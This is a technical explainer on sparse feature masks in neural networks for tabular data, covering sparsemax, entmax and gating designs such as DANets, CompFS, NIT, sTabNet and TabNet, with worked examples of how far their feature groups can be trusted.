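# Learned sparse feature masks in neural networks for tabular data: what their feature groups show and how far to trust them

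## Feature masks, feature groups and two meanings of "correlated"

A feature mask is a list of weights, one for each column of a table. A neural network learns these weights during training and multiplies each column by its weight before the next layer. In a sparse mask, many weights are exactly zero, which removes their columns from the calculation. People who build such networks often read the remaining columns as a group of features that the model uses together, and perhaps that are also related in the world. Either reading may be right, but the mask alone doesn't establish either one, and they are easy to confuse because the literature uses "correlated" for two different things.

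### Tables and their columns

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is one case, and each column is one attribute, called a feature in machine learning. In a prediction task, each row also has a target, the value that the model should output. *DANETs* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a health check to motivate its network. Each row is a patient, the columns are height, weight, a liver reading and a kidney reading, and the target is a score for overall health.

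An image is also a grid of numbers, but every pixel measures light intensity, whereas the columns of a table can differ in range and even in type, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out. Adjacent pixels also usually show parts of the same object, so a network for images can start by combining small patches of them. The order of a table's columns has no such meaning, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*. Moving the kidney column between height and weight would not change the information in the table, so column order doesn't indicate which columns a network should combine.

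An ordinary fully connected network takes every column as input, and useless columns harm it more than they harm other models. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) suggests this is because such a network learns equally well from rotated data, in which, for example, mixtures of height and weight replace the two original columns. To discard a useless column, the network must therefore first find which directions in the data were the original columns. A mask acts directly on the original columns, so the network doesn't have to find them.

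The accuracy argument for choosing columns is weaker than it was. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for prediction on small tables, by keeping two informative columns and adding random ones until the table had 512 columns. TabPFN's performance stayed high and stable. The other reason for choosing columns is to learn which ones matter. One breast cancer dataset that Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) use in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* has 54,676 columns and 151 samples. A laboratory can follow up a handful of genes from it, but hardly tens of thousands.

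### What a mask does

Write a row as x and a mask as m, each with one entry per feature. The masked row is

x′ = m ⊙ x, which means x′ᵢ = mᵢ · xᵢ for every feature i.

The symbol ⊙ stands for element-wise multiplication. If a patient has height 170, weight 80, liver reading 30 and kidney reading 0.9, the mask (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) turns these values into (102, 32, 0, 0). The features with non-zero mask entries, here height and weight, are the mask's support, which people read as a group. These networks often have several masks side by side, so a second one might keep the liver and kidney readings.

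However, zero is a meaningful value in some columns. *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles* (Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂, where x̂ holds the mean of each column, so a feature that the mask drops takes its average value instead of zero. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses the same formula but fills x̂ with random draws from each column's distribution.

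A shared mask is the same for every row. DANets use shared masks, as does the Feature Selection Layer that Suwa and colleagues adapt. They place one trainable weight per feature in front of an already trained network, freeze the network, and train only the new weights. A penalty on weight size pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and a cut-off sets negative weights to zero.

A per-row mask is computed from the row x as m = s(x), where s is a network called the selector. A second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from the masked row. TabNet, the best-known design with per-row masks, computes several of them in succession for each row. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) applies TabNet to 56 features of genetic variants in prostate cancer and stores the masks for every case.

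The case for per-row masks is that different features may matter for different patients, since diagnostic pathways differ, as Ellinson and colleagues observe. They also give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above that. A shared mask has to keep five features, the temperature and all four drinks, while a per-row mask needs only three on a cold day and four on a warm one. The DANets paper argues that a network which selects different features for different rows can hardly capture stable relations between features. This objection is fair if the aim is one list of groups for a whole dataset, but it is weak for the café, where the relations change with the temperature. Another weakness of per-row masks is leakage, where the choice of mask can give the predictor information about the features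 that the mask dropped.

### Two meanings of "correlated"

The DANets paper describes its masks as a way to group "correlative" features. Its experiment tests whether the masks group features that the target formula combines, whereas a statistician would take "correlative" to mean features whose values go together in the data, as height and weight do. Chen and colleagues drew 11 uncorrelated features from a Gaussian distribution and computed the target from a formula. In one case the target was the sum of a non-linear function of v₆ + v₇ and the same function of v₅ + v₈. They counted it a success that one mask selected v₆ and v₇ and the other v₅ and v₈, although the features in each pair are related only through the target formula.

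Imrie and colleagues distinguish the two ideas. They define their groups by how features jointly predict the target, whereas the earlier methods they mention take groups, such as neighbouring pixels, from the correlation structure of the inputs.

Either relation can hold without the other. Let a and b be height and weight, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- y = a + b, where a and b have correlation 0.5. The inputs are statistically dependent, since a tall patient is probably a heavy one. The formula only adds them, though: one more unit of b raises y by one, whatever a is.
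- y = a · b, where a and b are independent. Height now gives no information about weight. But one more unit of b changes y by a, so it raises the target for a tall patient and lowers it for a short one.

Real tables usually contain both relations, and their effects can cancel. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, consider y = a + b + c·a·b. With c = 0 and independent inputs, a and b each explain half the variance of y on their own, and together they explain all of it. Now set c = √6 and give a and b a correlation of 0.5. The variance of y is 10.5, of which 3 comes from the sum and 7.5 from the product. Given only a, the expected value of b is 0.5a, so the expected value of y is 1.5a + 0.5√6·a². This has variance 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, which is again half the variance of y. The product makes the pair more informative than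 its parts, but the correlation makes the parts redundant by the same amount. Each set of features therefore explains the same share of the variance in both cases.

The same paper gives house prices as a less contrived example. Longitude and latitude are of little use alone but very useful in combination with the other features, because together they fix the location. Distance from the ocean is useful alone, but a model could do without it because it can be worked out from longitude and latitude.

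### Features used together

The second relation needs an exact definition. A function f uses a and b together, or a and b interact in f, when f is not additive in them: no choice of functions g and h gives

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b).

We can test additivity with four evaluations of f. If f is additive, so that f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), then f(a₁, b₁) − f(a₀, b₁) − f(a₁, b₀) + f(a₀, b₀) equals zero for every choice of values, because each g and h term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For f = a · b with values 0 and 1, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the product is not additive. The test does not use the correlation between a and b.

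*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) extends the definition to larger sets. A set of features interacts in f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the set. In ab + bc + ca, each pair of features interacts but the triple does not, because every term leaves out one of the three features. The triple does interact in the product abc. A mask that keeps a, b and c looks the same for both functions, and also for a + b + c, where no features interact.

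Whether two features interact also depends on what counts as the output. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is not additive, but its logarithm, log(weight) − 2·log(height), is. For classifiers, Enouen and Liu apply the definition to the log-odds, the score that the model converts into a probability. Imrie and colleagues likewise allow a final transformation after adding up the groups' contributions. This matters for their simplest test, in which the label is 1 if x₁ > 0.55 or x₂ > 0.55. They treat x₁ and x₂ as separate groups, although the label itself fails the four-point check (1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1), because once one condition holds, the other makes no difference. The features are separate only in a score that counts how many conditions hold, before a threshold turns the count into a label.

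### What a mask may be about

Suppose a trained network's only mask gives the weight column a zero. One could draw three different conclusions: that weight has no bearing on health, that this network does not use weight, or that networks trained in this way do not use it. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, between the process that generated the data, one fitted model, and the learning algorithm together with the models it produces.

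*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows that a feature can be related to a model's inputs without being used by the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, in two ways. The method that breaks the dependence between features gave body mass index no credit, which is correct because it was not an input to the model. The method that respects correlations gave it some credit because body mass index is informative about the features the model did use.

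They argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs to learn about the biology. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the version that accounts for correlations ranked more of the true genes near the top. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the drawbacks of both versions. The one that ignores correlations queries the model on combinations of values that never occur in practice, and the one that accounts for them inherits any errors in the estimated correlations.

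The remaining claim, about networks trained in the same way, needs more than one network. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, split the expected squared error of an explanation, measured against the true relationship, into a squared bias and a variance over repeated training. They estimate the variance by refitting the model on resampled data and comparing the explanations. If eleven of twenty health networks keep height and drop weight while nine do the reverse, each mask may describe its own network perfectly, but the split shows that the training procedure does not consistently select either of two columns that carry much the same information. A single network would not have revealed this. If all twenty drop weight, the variance is zero, but the bias may still be large, for instance because the sparsity penalty always removes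 the noisier of two correlated columns.

### Faithfulness and two error rates

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that a judge could trust a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that someone will reoffend. People can make the same mistake with masks. Doctors expect height and weight to be grouped, so a mask that keeps both will convince a doctor whether or not the network combines them.

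Masks have one advantage over explanations added afterwards, because the network computes with them. If a shared mask multiplies a column by zero, nothing from that column passes through the mask. The column may still enter elsewhere. DANets, for example, feeds the raw features in again through shortcuts that have their own masks. A non-zero weight doesn't guarantee that the network uses the column, because the next layer can discard what it receives. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that researchers can assess an explanation's faithfulness only through proxies, and that different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

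The claim about the data is easier to score if someone generated the data from a known formula. Researchers then report the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of relevant features that the method selected, and the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. Suppose the target formula uses four of the health table's ten columns: height, weight, liver and kidney. A mask keeps height, weight, liver, shoe size and the patient's file number. It includes three of the four relevant features, so the TPR is 75%. Two of its five features are irrelevant, so the FDR is 40%.

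Suwa and colleagues report the same quantities under other names, with one minus the FDR in place of the FDR. On a synthetic table with 30 informative columns among 100, they selected the 30 features with the largest weights and got 0.906 on both measures, or about 27 correct features out of 30. The second figure adds no information, because the two measures are always equal when a method selects exactly as many features as are relevant: for each relevant feature it misses, it selects an irrelevant one.

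Neither rate depends on how the masks group features. If the formula combines height with weight and the liver reading with the kidney reading, two masks that pair height with the liver reading and weight with the kidney reading still have a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 0%.

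## Building masks shared by all rows

A shared mask is the same for every row, so a network can store it as one score per column and train these scores like any other weights. Designs differ in how they turn the scores into a mask with exact zeros and in how the network uses the resulting feature groups. The second choice matters more for interpreting the groups, because in some networks features from different groups can still interact.

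### From scores to exact zeros

Suppose that height, weight and the liver reading have the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The usual way to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1 is the softmax function:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Here softmax gives about (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). The exponential of any number is positive, so softmax never removes a column. One could set small weights to zero afterwards, but then the group would depend on the cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps the liver reading, while 0.2 removes it.

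Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that produces zeros by itself. Among all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, sparsemax picks the one closest to the scores. This amounts to subtracting a threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

sparsemax(z)ᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0), where τ makes the weights add up to 1.

We find τ by sorting the scores in descending order and taking the largest k for which 1 + k · (the k-th score) exceeds the sum of the first k scores. This condition holds for k = 2, where 1 + 2 · 0.8 = 2.6 exceeds the sum of 1.8, but not for k = 3, where 1 + 3 · 0.1 = 1.3 is less than the sum of 1.9. Two columns therefore get nonzero weights, τ is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the mask is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

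Softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, called entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) introduced in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a work on machine translation and word inflection. For a setting α > 1, entmax chooses the weights p that maximise

Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ^α) / (α(α − 1)).

The first sum is largest when the top score gets all the weight, and the second is largest when the weight is spread evenly. With α = 2 the result is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax. In the softmax limit, the slope of the second sum at pᵢ = 0 is infinite, so giving a column a tiny weight always increases the total of the two sums, however low its score. For α > 1 the slope is finite, so a column with a low enough score gets zero weight.

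The solution again has a threshold: pᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)). For α = 1.5, which DANets use, this means halving the scores, subtracting τ and squaring. In the example, τ is about −0.227, so the weights are 0.727², 0.627² and 0.277², or about (0.53, 0.39, 0.08). This mask keeps the liver reading, which sparsemax dropped. If the other two scores stay the same, sparsemax drops the liver reading at any score up to 0.4, while 1.5-entmax drops it only at about −0.51 or below. Larger values of α generally give sparser results, as *EntmaxKV* (2026), a paper on entmax attention, notes.

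The zeros also depend on the gaps between scores. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, but tripling all three scores turns the 1.5-entmax mask into (0.71, 0.29, 0). Training can therefore make a mask sparser by moving the scores apart. The gap needed to remove a column shrinks as the table gets wider. If ten columns in an 11-column table have equal scores, 1.5-entmax drops the other column when its score is about 0.63 lower. With 2,000 columns, a gap of 0.045 is enough. Random starting scores can easily differ by that much, so a wide table may lose columns by chance before training begins.

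A column that has dropped out may find it hard to return. Martins and Astudillo worked out how the sparsemax weights respond to small changes in the scores. If S is the support, then

∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ = δᵢⱼ − 1/|S| when i and j are both in S, and 0 otherwise,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 if not. A dropped column thus gets no gradient, and the gradients of the surviving scores add up to zero. Plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the surviving scores unchanged, which means that the threshold stays where it is or, when another column drops out, rises. It never falls, so under plain gradient descent a column that leaves a shared sparsemax mask is gone for good. The formula that Peters and colleagues derived for entmax also gives dropped columns no gradient, but with α = 1.5 the threshold falls when the surviving scores move closer together, and this can let a column back in. Optimisers with momentum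 do not follow these rules exactly. Even so, early accidents can persist, which is one reason why two training runs may end with different masks.

### Random gates

Sparsemax and entmax weights add up to 1, so raising one column's weight lowers the weight left for the others, and at least one column always has a nonzero weight. A gate is a separate on-off switch for each column, so a mask made of gates can keep every column or none. However, a switch has no gradient to train with, because a small change in the probability of switching a column on usually leaves the sampled 0 or 1 unchanged.

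CompFS, the network of Imrie and colleagues, gets round this with a relaxed Bernoulli gate. Each column k has a trainable selection probability πₖ. At each training step the network draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

m̃ₖ = σ( [log(πₖ/(1 − πₖ)) + log(U/(1 − U))] / T ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The randomness now comes from U, which does not depend on πₖ, so the gate has a gradient with respect to πₖ. Lowering the temperature T brings the gate closer to 0 or 1. For example, if πₖ = 0.8 and U = 0.1, the expression in square brackets is about −0.81, so the gate is 0.31 at T = 1 and 0.0003 at T = 0.1. If U = 0.5 instead, the expression is about 1.39, and the gate is 0.80 at T = 1 and almost 1 at T = 0.1. The expression is positive whenever U exceeds 1 − πₖ, so the gate exceeds 0.5 with probability πₖ at any temperature.

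A relaxed gate is never exactly 0 or 1. CompFS produces exact zeros only after training, when the user picks a cut-off λ and the network keeps the columns with πₖ > λ. It therefore has a milder form of the cut-off problem of softmax. The choice of λ hardly matters if training has pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. However, a column with πₖ = 0.3 was open in nearly a third of the training steps, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes it from the group even though the rest of the network was trained with it.

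### Groups that mix in later layers

DANets form groups in a unit that Chen and colleagues call an abstract layer. In the first such layer, the input x is the row itself, and each mask leads to the following steps:

1. The layer computes the mask m = entmax(w) from the trainable scores w, with α = 1.5, and multiplies it into the input to get x′ = m ⊙ x.
2. Two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, each turn x′ into a list of d numbers. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales these numbers to a common mean and spread across a batch of rows.
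3. The first list becomes a gate, q = sigmoid(BN(W₁x′)), with values between 0 and 1, and the gate multiplies the second list: h = ReLU(q ⊙ BN(W₂x′)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The product in the last step isn't additive, so features under the same mask can interact, but they don't have to. A layer has K masks, each with its own weight matrices, and adds up their K lists of outputs. Up to this point, features can interact only if they share a mask. If one mask keeps height and weight and another keeps the liver and kidney readings, each output of the layer has the form g(height, weight) + h(liver, kidney), so height and the liver reading don't interact.

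The next layer takes these sums as its inputs, so the groups no longer stay separate. If it computes anything like a square, then (g + h)² = g² + 2gh + h², and the 2gh term makes height interact with the liver reading. The later masks do not prevent this, because they select from the previous layer's outputs, each of which already combines all K groups. Two columns that never share a mask may therefore still interact in a DANet, so its groups show only which columns enter the network together.

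Raw columns also enter at every level. Chen and colleagues build the network from blocks, each computing

fᵢ = Gᵢ(fᵢ₋₁) + gᵢ(x).

Gᵢ is a pair of abstract layers that process the previous block's output. The shortcut gᵢ is a single abstract layer that applies its own masks to the original row x, followed by dropout, which randomly sets some of its outputs to zero during training. The shortcut supplies information that the main path may have lost, but it also adds masks that a reader has to consider. DANet-20 has 20 abstract layers on its main path, so it has ten blocks and ten shortcuts. Each layer has five masks, so 55 masks act on the raw columns, five in the first layer and 50 in the shortcuts. The other 95 select among learned quantities that have no names.

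Chen and colleagues train the whole network, including the masks, on prediction error alone. The loss has no term that rewards small groups or discourages two masks from keeping the same columns, so the sparsity comes from entmax, and the masks differ only because of their random starting points and the prediction task. After training, the mask can be merged into the network by multiplying column j of each weight matrix by mⱼ, which makes the network faster without changing its outputs. The size of a non-zero mask weight therefore has little meaning without the weights it multiplies.

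*Group-Connected Multilayer Perceptron Networks* (Kachuee, Darabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a network called GMLP, which has k groups of m slots each, with both numbers fixed before training. Each slot is meant to select one column. The network learns a table of scores with one row per slot and one entry per column, and applies a softmax with temperature T to each row. For the scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), this gives weights of (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) at T = 1 and (0.88, 0.12, 0.0001) at T = 0.1. Kachuee and colleagues lower T from 1.0 to 0.01 during training. Early on, each slot holds a blend of columns, so every score gets a useful gradient. By the end, the slot in this example consists almost entirely of the column with the highest score. Sparsemax would give a mixture of two columns for the same scores.

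The loss also includes the entropy of each slot's softmax, computed at T = 1, so training favors putting nearly all the weight on one column. Unlike the temperature, which sharpens the softmax without changing the scores, the entropy term moves the scores apart. A penalty on the size of the scores keeps them from growing without limit. When Kachuee and colleagues removed both the temperature and the entropy term on an image dataset with shuffled pixels, accuracy fell clearly, but using either one alone worked about as well as using both.

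Each GMLP group then passes through its own small layer, and the network merges the groups in pairs. It repeats these steps, halving the number of groups each time, so only the earliest layers keep the groups apart, as in DANets. The fixed number of slots also distorts the groups. If two features interact, a group with four slots has two left to fill, either with other columns or with copies of the same ones. For a diabetes dataset with 116 columns, the chosen network had 352 groups of four slots, so each column filled about 12 slots on average. That many overlapping groups may help prediction, but they are a poor list of the relations in the data.

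### Groups that stay separate until the output

Feature groups that are separate in the first layer do not stay separate by themselves. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed this with the formula y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which has no interaction between the two pairs of features. The paper trained ten ordinary networks with four hidden layers and penalties on the size of the weights. Units in the first hidden layer mostly kept the pairs separate, but in the second, nearly every unit that depended on both features in a pair depended on all four features.

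Their remedy, NIT, divides the network above the first layer into B blocks with no connections between them and adds up the blocks' outputs. Each block has a gate for every feature, and the features whose gates are open form its group. The network's output is therefore a sum of functions, one for each group, so features that share no block cannot interact. This gives the groups a meaning that they lack in DANets. However, sharing a block does not show that two features interact, because they may still contribute additively.

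NIT controls group size through two terms in its loss. Let sᵦ be the number of open gates in block b. The first term is max(maxᵦ sᵦ − K, 0), which is zero while every group has at most K features and otherwise grows with the size of the largest group. The second is a constant λ times the average of sᵦ over the blocks in use. With K = 2 and blocks of 3, 2, 1 and 0 features, the first term is 1 and the second is 2λ.

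In the first of two training phases, the network learns the gates, using a variant that can reach exactly zero. Once no group exceeds K and the largest group size has stopped changing, Tsang and colleagues freeze the gates, switch off both penalties, reinitialize the remaining weights and train again. The final weights are therefore learned with the same masks that a reader sees, which avoids the mismatch that a late cut-off causes in CompFS.

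Several blocks may learn the same group, or one block may learn a subset of another's. Tsang and colleagues suggest merging such blocks afterwards, but they give no guarantee that training finds the correct interactions. In *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object that NIT shows the separate effects of only some features and loses accuracy because it leaves out everything beyond the learned interactions. Their variant gives each feature a separate curve, so a single feature's effect no longer needs a block to itself, and changes the penalty to favour pairs in the blocks.

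CompFS also adds its groups at the end, but its loss aims more directly at finding distinct ones. Each group i has its own vector of selection probabilities πᵢ, an encoder that turns the gated row into a list of numbers, and a small predictor of its own. A joint predictor adds up linear functions of all the encoders' outputs and applies a final transformation, such as softmax for class probabilities. The loss is

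Σᵢ [prediction error of group i + β · (mean of πᵢ)²] + β_E · (prediction error of the sum) + β_R · Σ_{i<j} πᵢ · πⱼ.

The joint prediction error trains the groups to predict the target well together. The separate errors train each group to predict it as well as possible alone, so that each carries information of its own. But a group predicts best alone when it contains all the relevant features, so if the loss contained only prediction errors, every group would tend to become the same full list.

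Squaring the mean penalizes large groups more heavily per column. In a table with ten columns, a group that certainly keeps three of them has a mean of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.09β, while a group that certainly keeps one has a penalty of 0.01β. Adding a column raises the larger group's penalty by 0.07β but the smaller group's by only 0.03β. A penalty on the number of columns would rise by the same amount in both cases, as does the average in NIT. Imrie and colleagues chose the square because they want as many small groups as the prediction task allows. If the target is a + b + c + d, four groups of one column have a total penalty of 0.04β, compared with 0.16β for a single group of four. If the target is the product abcd, splitting the group ruins the prediction, so the prediction error should keep the four columns in one group.

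The last term multiplies the selection probabilities of each pair of groups, column by column, and adds up the results. If two groups both select height with probability 1, this adds β_R to the penalty. The term prevents the groups from becoming copies of one another, but it also penalises real overlap. Suppose the target is ab + ac. The correct groups {a, b} and {a, c} have a penalty of 0.08β for their sizes plus β_R for sharing a, while a single group {a, b, c} has a penalty of 0.09β. The merged group therefore has the lower total penalty whenever β_R exceeds 0.01β. Imrie and colleagues list overlapping groups as one of the method's weaknesses, and in their test of this case it usually returned the merged group.

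### Learning the groups or fixing them

A network can also receive its groups before training. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the forest*, do this in a network called sTabNet, whose first layer computes

H = σ(X(A ⊙ W)).

X is the table, W is the matrix of trainable weights, σ is a non-linear function, and A is a matrix of zeros and ones with one row per feature and one column per neuron. Each column of A is a mask that connects one neuron to one group of features, and training does not change it. For gene data, A can come from Gene Ontology, a database that assigns genes to biological functions. A separate attention layer computes the importance of individual features.

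For tables without such a database, sTabNet derives the groups from the data. It connects two features if their cosine similarity across all rows is above 0.5 or below −0.5. It then takes three random walks of five steps from each feature along these connections, and the features on each walk form the group for one neuron. A table with 1,000 columns therefore yields 3,000 neurons. Each walk visits at most five features, so the layer has at most 15,000 weights, compared with 3 million if it were fully connected.

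The walks don't use the target, so they group features that correlate with each other. If the target is a · b and the two features are independent, no connection links them, and they could share a group only through a path of other features. Features without any similar partner remain isolated, a limitation that Raieli and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of similarity measure also matters, because cosine similarity equals correlation only for columns with a mean of zero. For example, the raw values of independent heights of 170 ± 10 cm and weights of 80 ± 15 kg have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 because both columns are positive and far from zero.

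Fixing the groups has clear advantages when a table has many columns and few rows. The network has fewer weights that can fit noise, and Raieli and colleagues found that leaving out regularization such as dropout had only a minimal effect. Groups from a database have names and stay the same across training runs. They are also unaffected by the chance events early in training that shape an entmax mask.

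Kachuee and colleagues argue for learning the groups because grouping columns beforehand, by clustering them or taking the groups from a trained tree model, adds work and limits how well the groups can suit the prediction task. A more basic reason, for someone who wants to discover groups, is that the masks of a network with fixed groups only show the groups its designer chose. High accuracy does not confirm those groups either. An earlier version of the sTabNet work, *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024), reports similar results on gene data with groups from Gene Ontology and groups from random walks. This helps users without a database, but it also means that the accuracy did not depend on having the biologically correct groups. Showing that the grouping helped at all would require comparing it with random groups of the same sizes.

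Fixed groups suit someone who trusts an existing grouping and wants a smaller network or a weight for each known pathway. Finding out which features belong together requires learning the masks, which may vary from run to run.

### How many groups

For each of these networks, the designer sets the number of groups, an upper limit on it, or a rule that produces it, so none of them learns the number entirely from the data.

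| Network | Number of groups | Size of a group | Where groups can first mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANets | K per layer; 5 by default, 8 for tables with many columns | No limit | Second layer |
| GMLP | k, from a search over settings | Exactly m slots | First merging of pairs |
| CompFS | Upper limit; 5 in the synthetic tests | Penalty on large groups | Only in the final sum |
| NIT | Upper limit B; 20 in the experiments | At most K features | Only in the final sum |
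| sTabNet | From a database, or three walks per feature | From the database, or at most five features | Second layer |

Groups are safer to interpret when their number is set as an upper limit, because the penalties can empty unneeded groups. In the CompFS tests with five groups available, the network usually returned about two when the formula had two separate groups. The limit still has to be high enough, and the penalty weights also affect the groups. A larger β_R merges overlapping groups, and a larger β removes weak features. Imrie and colleagues concede that these extra settings could be hard to tune in practice, where nobody knows the true groups.

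For DANets, Chen and colleagues chose K, the number of masks per layer, by accuracy. On a forest-cover dataset with 54 columns, DANet-20 reached 96.18% with one mask per layer and 97.23% with either five or 20. On a dataset with 2,000 columns, accuracy rose from 89.13% with one mask to 89.58% with eight and 89.63% with 20. These figures suggest that using more than five or eight masks per layer adds little accuracy, but they do not measure how many feature groups the data contain. Even with K = 1, the network has eleven masks on the raw columns, and later layers can combine features that those masks separate.

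Accuracy is more informative about the size limit in NIT, because the limit there restricts what the network can compute. Tsang and colleagues start with a size limit of K = 2 and raise it until the error comes close to that of an unrestricted model. On a bike-rental dataset with 15 columns, the error fell from 0.31 at K = 2 to 0.26 at K = 3 and 0.24 at K = 4, while an ordinary network reached 0.22. The pairs found at K = 2 are therefore probably fragments of larger interactions, but little besides the higher error would have shown this to someone who stopped there.

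## Building masks that change from row to row

A designer might want a different mask for each row because the relevant features can change from case to case, as in the café example. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) gives the example of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, where capital gain may matter more if the person is middle-aged.

The drawback of per-row masks is their number. A TabNet with five steps computes 50,000 masks for a table of 10,000 rows, while DANet-20 has 55 masks on the raw columns for the whole table. Chen and colleagues object that TabNet's masks hardly capture stable relations. Their objection rests on the assumption that a table has underlying groups that hold for all its rows. If it does, a user of per-row masks has to reconstruct these groups from thousands of slightly different supports.

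Some differences between supports mean little. In the earlier sparsemax example, height and weight had scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the liver reading stayed out of the mask at any score up to 0.4. Two similar patients whose liver readings score 0.39 and 0.41 therefore get different groups, although the second patient's liver reading has a weight of only 0.007.

### How much accuracy per-row masks add

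In the published version of the paper, Arık and Pfister (2021) tested TabNet on three synthetic datasets in which the relevant features differ from row to row. In Syn4, a switch feature, X₁₁, determines whether the target depends on X₁ and X₂ or on X₃ to X₆. A mask shared by all rows has to keep all seven features, while a per-row mask needs only three or five. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one and is 0.5 for guessing.

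| Features used for prediction | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Only features that matter in some row | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| TabNet's choice for each row | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing features that are irrelevant in every row, which a shared mask can also do. Choosing features separately for each row adds 0.002, 0.005 and 0.020, and the first gain is far smaller than the variation between TabNet's training runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of per-row masks, because TabNet has a different architecture from the other networks and had to find the relevant features, while the network in the second row of the table was given the correct list. Even so, the gain over a good shared list is small on datasets that should favour per-row masks.

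Per-row masks can give a shorter and more specific list of features for each case. This is a better argument for them than the poker-hand result that Arık and Pfister credit to per-row selection. In that test, TabNet classified 99.2% of hands correctly and an ordinary fully connected network 50%, but Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, trained an ordinary network that reached 99.7% on the same task.

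### Selector and predictor

Per-row masks require training a selector s as well as a predictor f, whose output is f(s(x) ⊙ x). Hard choices between 0 and 1 have no gradient, so a selector that makes them needs another training method. Arık and Pfister describe two earlier solutions. L2X trains the selector to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the target, meaning how much the selected values reduce uncertainty about the target. INVASE learns by trial and error, using an actor-critic method. It samples a selection, compares the resulting prediction with that of a baseline network that receives every feature, and makes the selection more likely if the two predictions are about equally good.

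INVASE needs three networks. In Arık and Pfister's comparison, these had 101,000 parameters in total, while TabNet had 26,000 to 31,000 because it uses the same layers to prepare both the prediction and the next mask. TabNet can also learn its masks without trial and error, since sparsemax has a gradient for the features it keeps.

In all these designs, the selector can read features that it then hides from the predictor, which makes leakage possible.

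### TabNet on a single row

TabNet processes a row in a fixed number of steps, and the designer sets this number. Arık and Pfister searched between three and ten. Let x be the row after batch normalisation, with each category of a non-numerical column represented by one trainable number. Step i then works as follows:

1. A fully connected layer with batch normalisation, together called hᵢ, turns a[i−1], a list of numbers from the previous step, into one score per feature.
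2. TabNet multiplies the scores by a prior, which records how much earlier steps used each feature, and applies sparsemax: M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] ⊙ hᵢ(a[i−1])).
3. The masked row M[i] ⊙ x passes through a feature transformer, typically four gated layers, of which all steps share two.
4. TabNet splits the result into d[i] and a[i]. It sets negative values in d[i] to zero and adds the rest to a running total for the prediction, while a[i] goes to the next step.

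After the last step, a linear layer turns the total into the output. The prior starts at 1 for every feature and changes by

P[i] = P[i−1] ⊙ (γ − M[i]),

where γ is a setting that controls reuse. Suppose the first mask for a patient is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) over height, weight, liver reading and kidney reading, and γ is 1.5. The prior becomes (0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.5). If the learned scores at the second step are (1.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1), sparsemax alone would give (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0). The prior changes the scores to (0.9, 0.22, 1.2, 0.15), and the mask becomes (0.35, 0, 0.65, 0). Height remains in use, but most of the weight moves to the liver reading.

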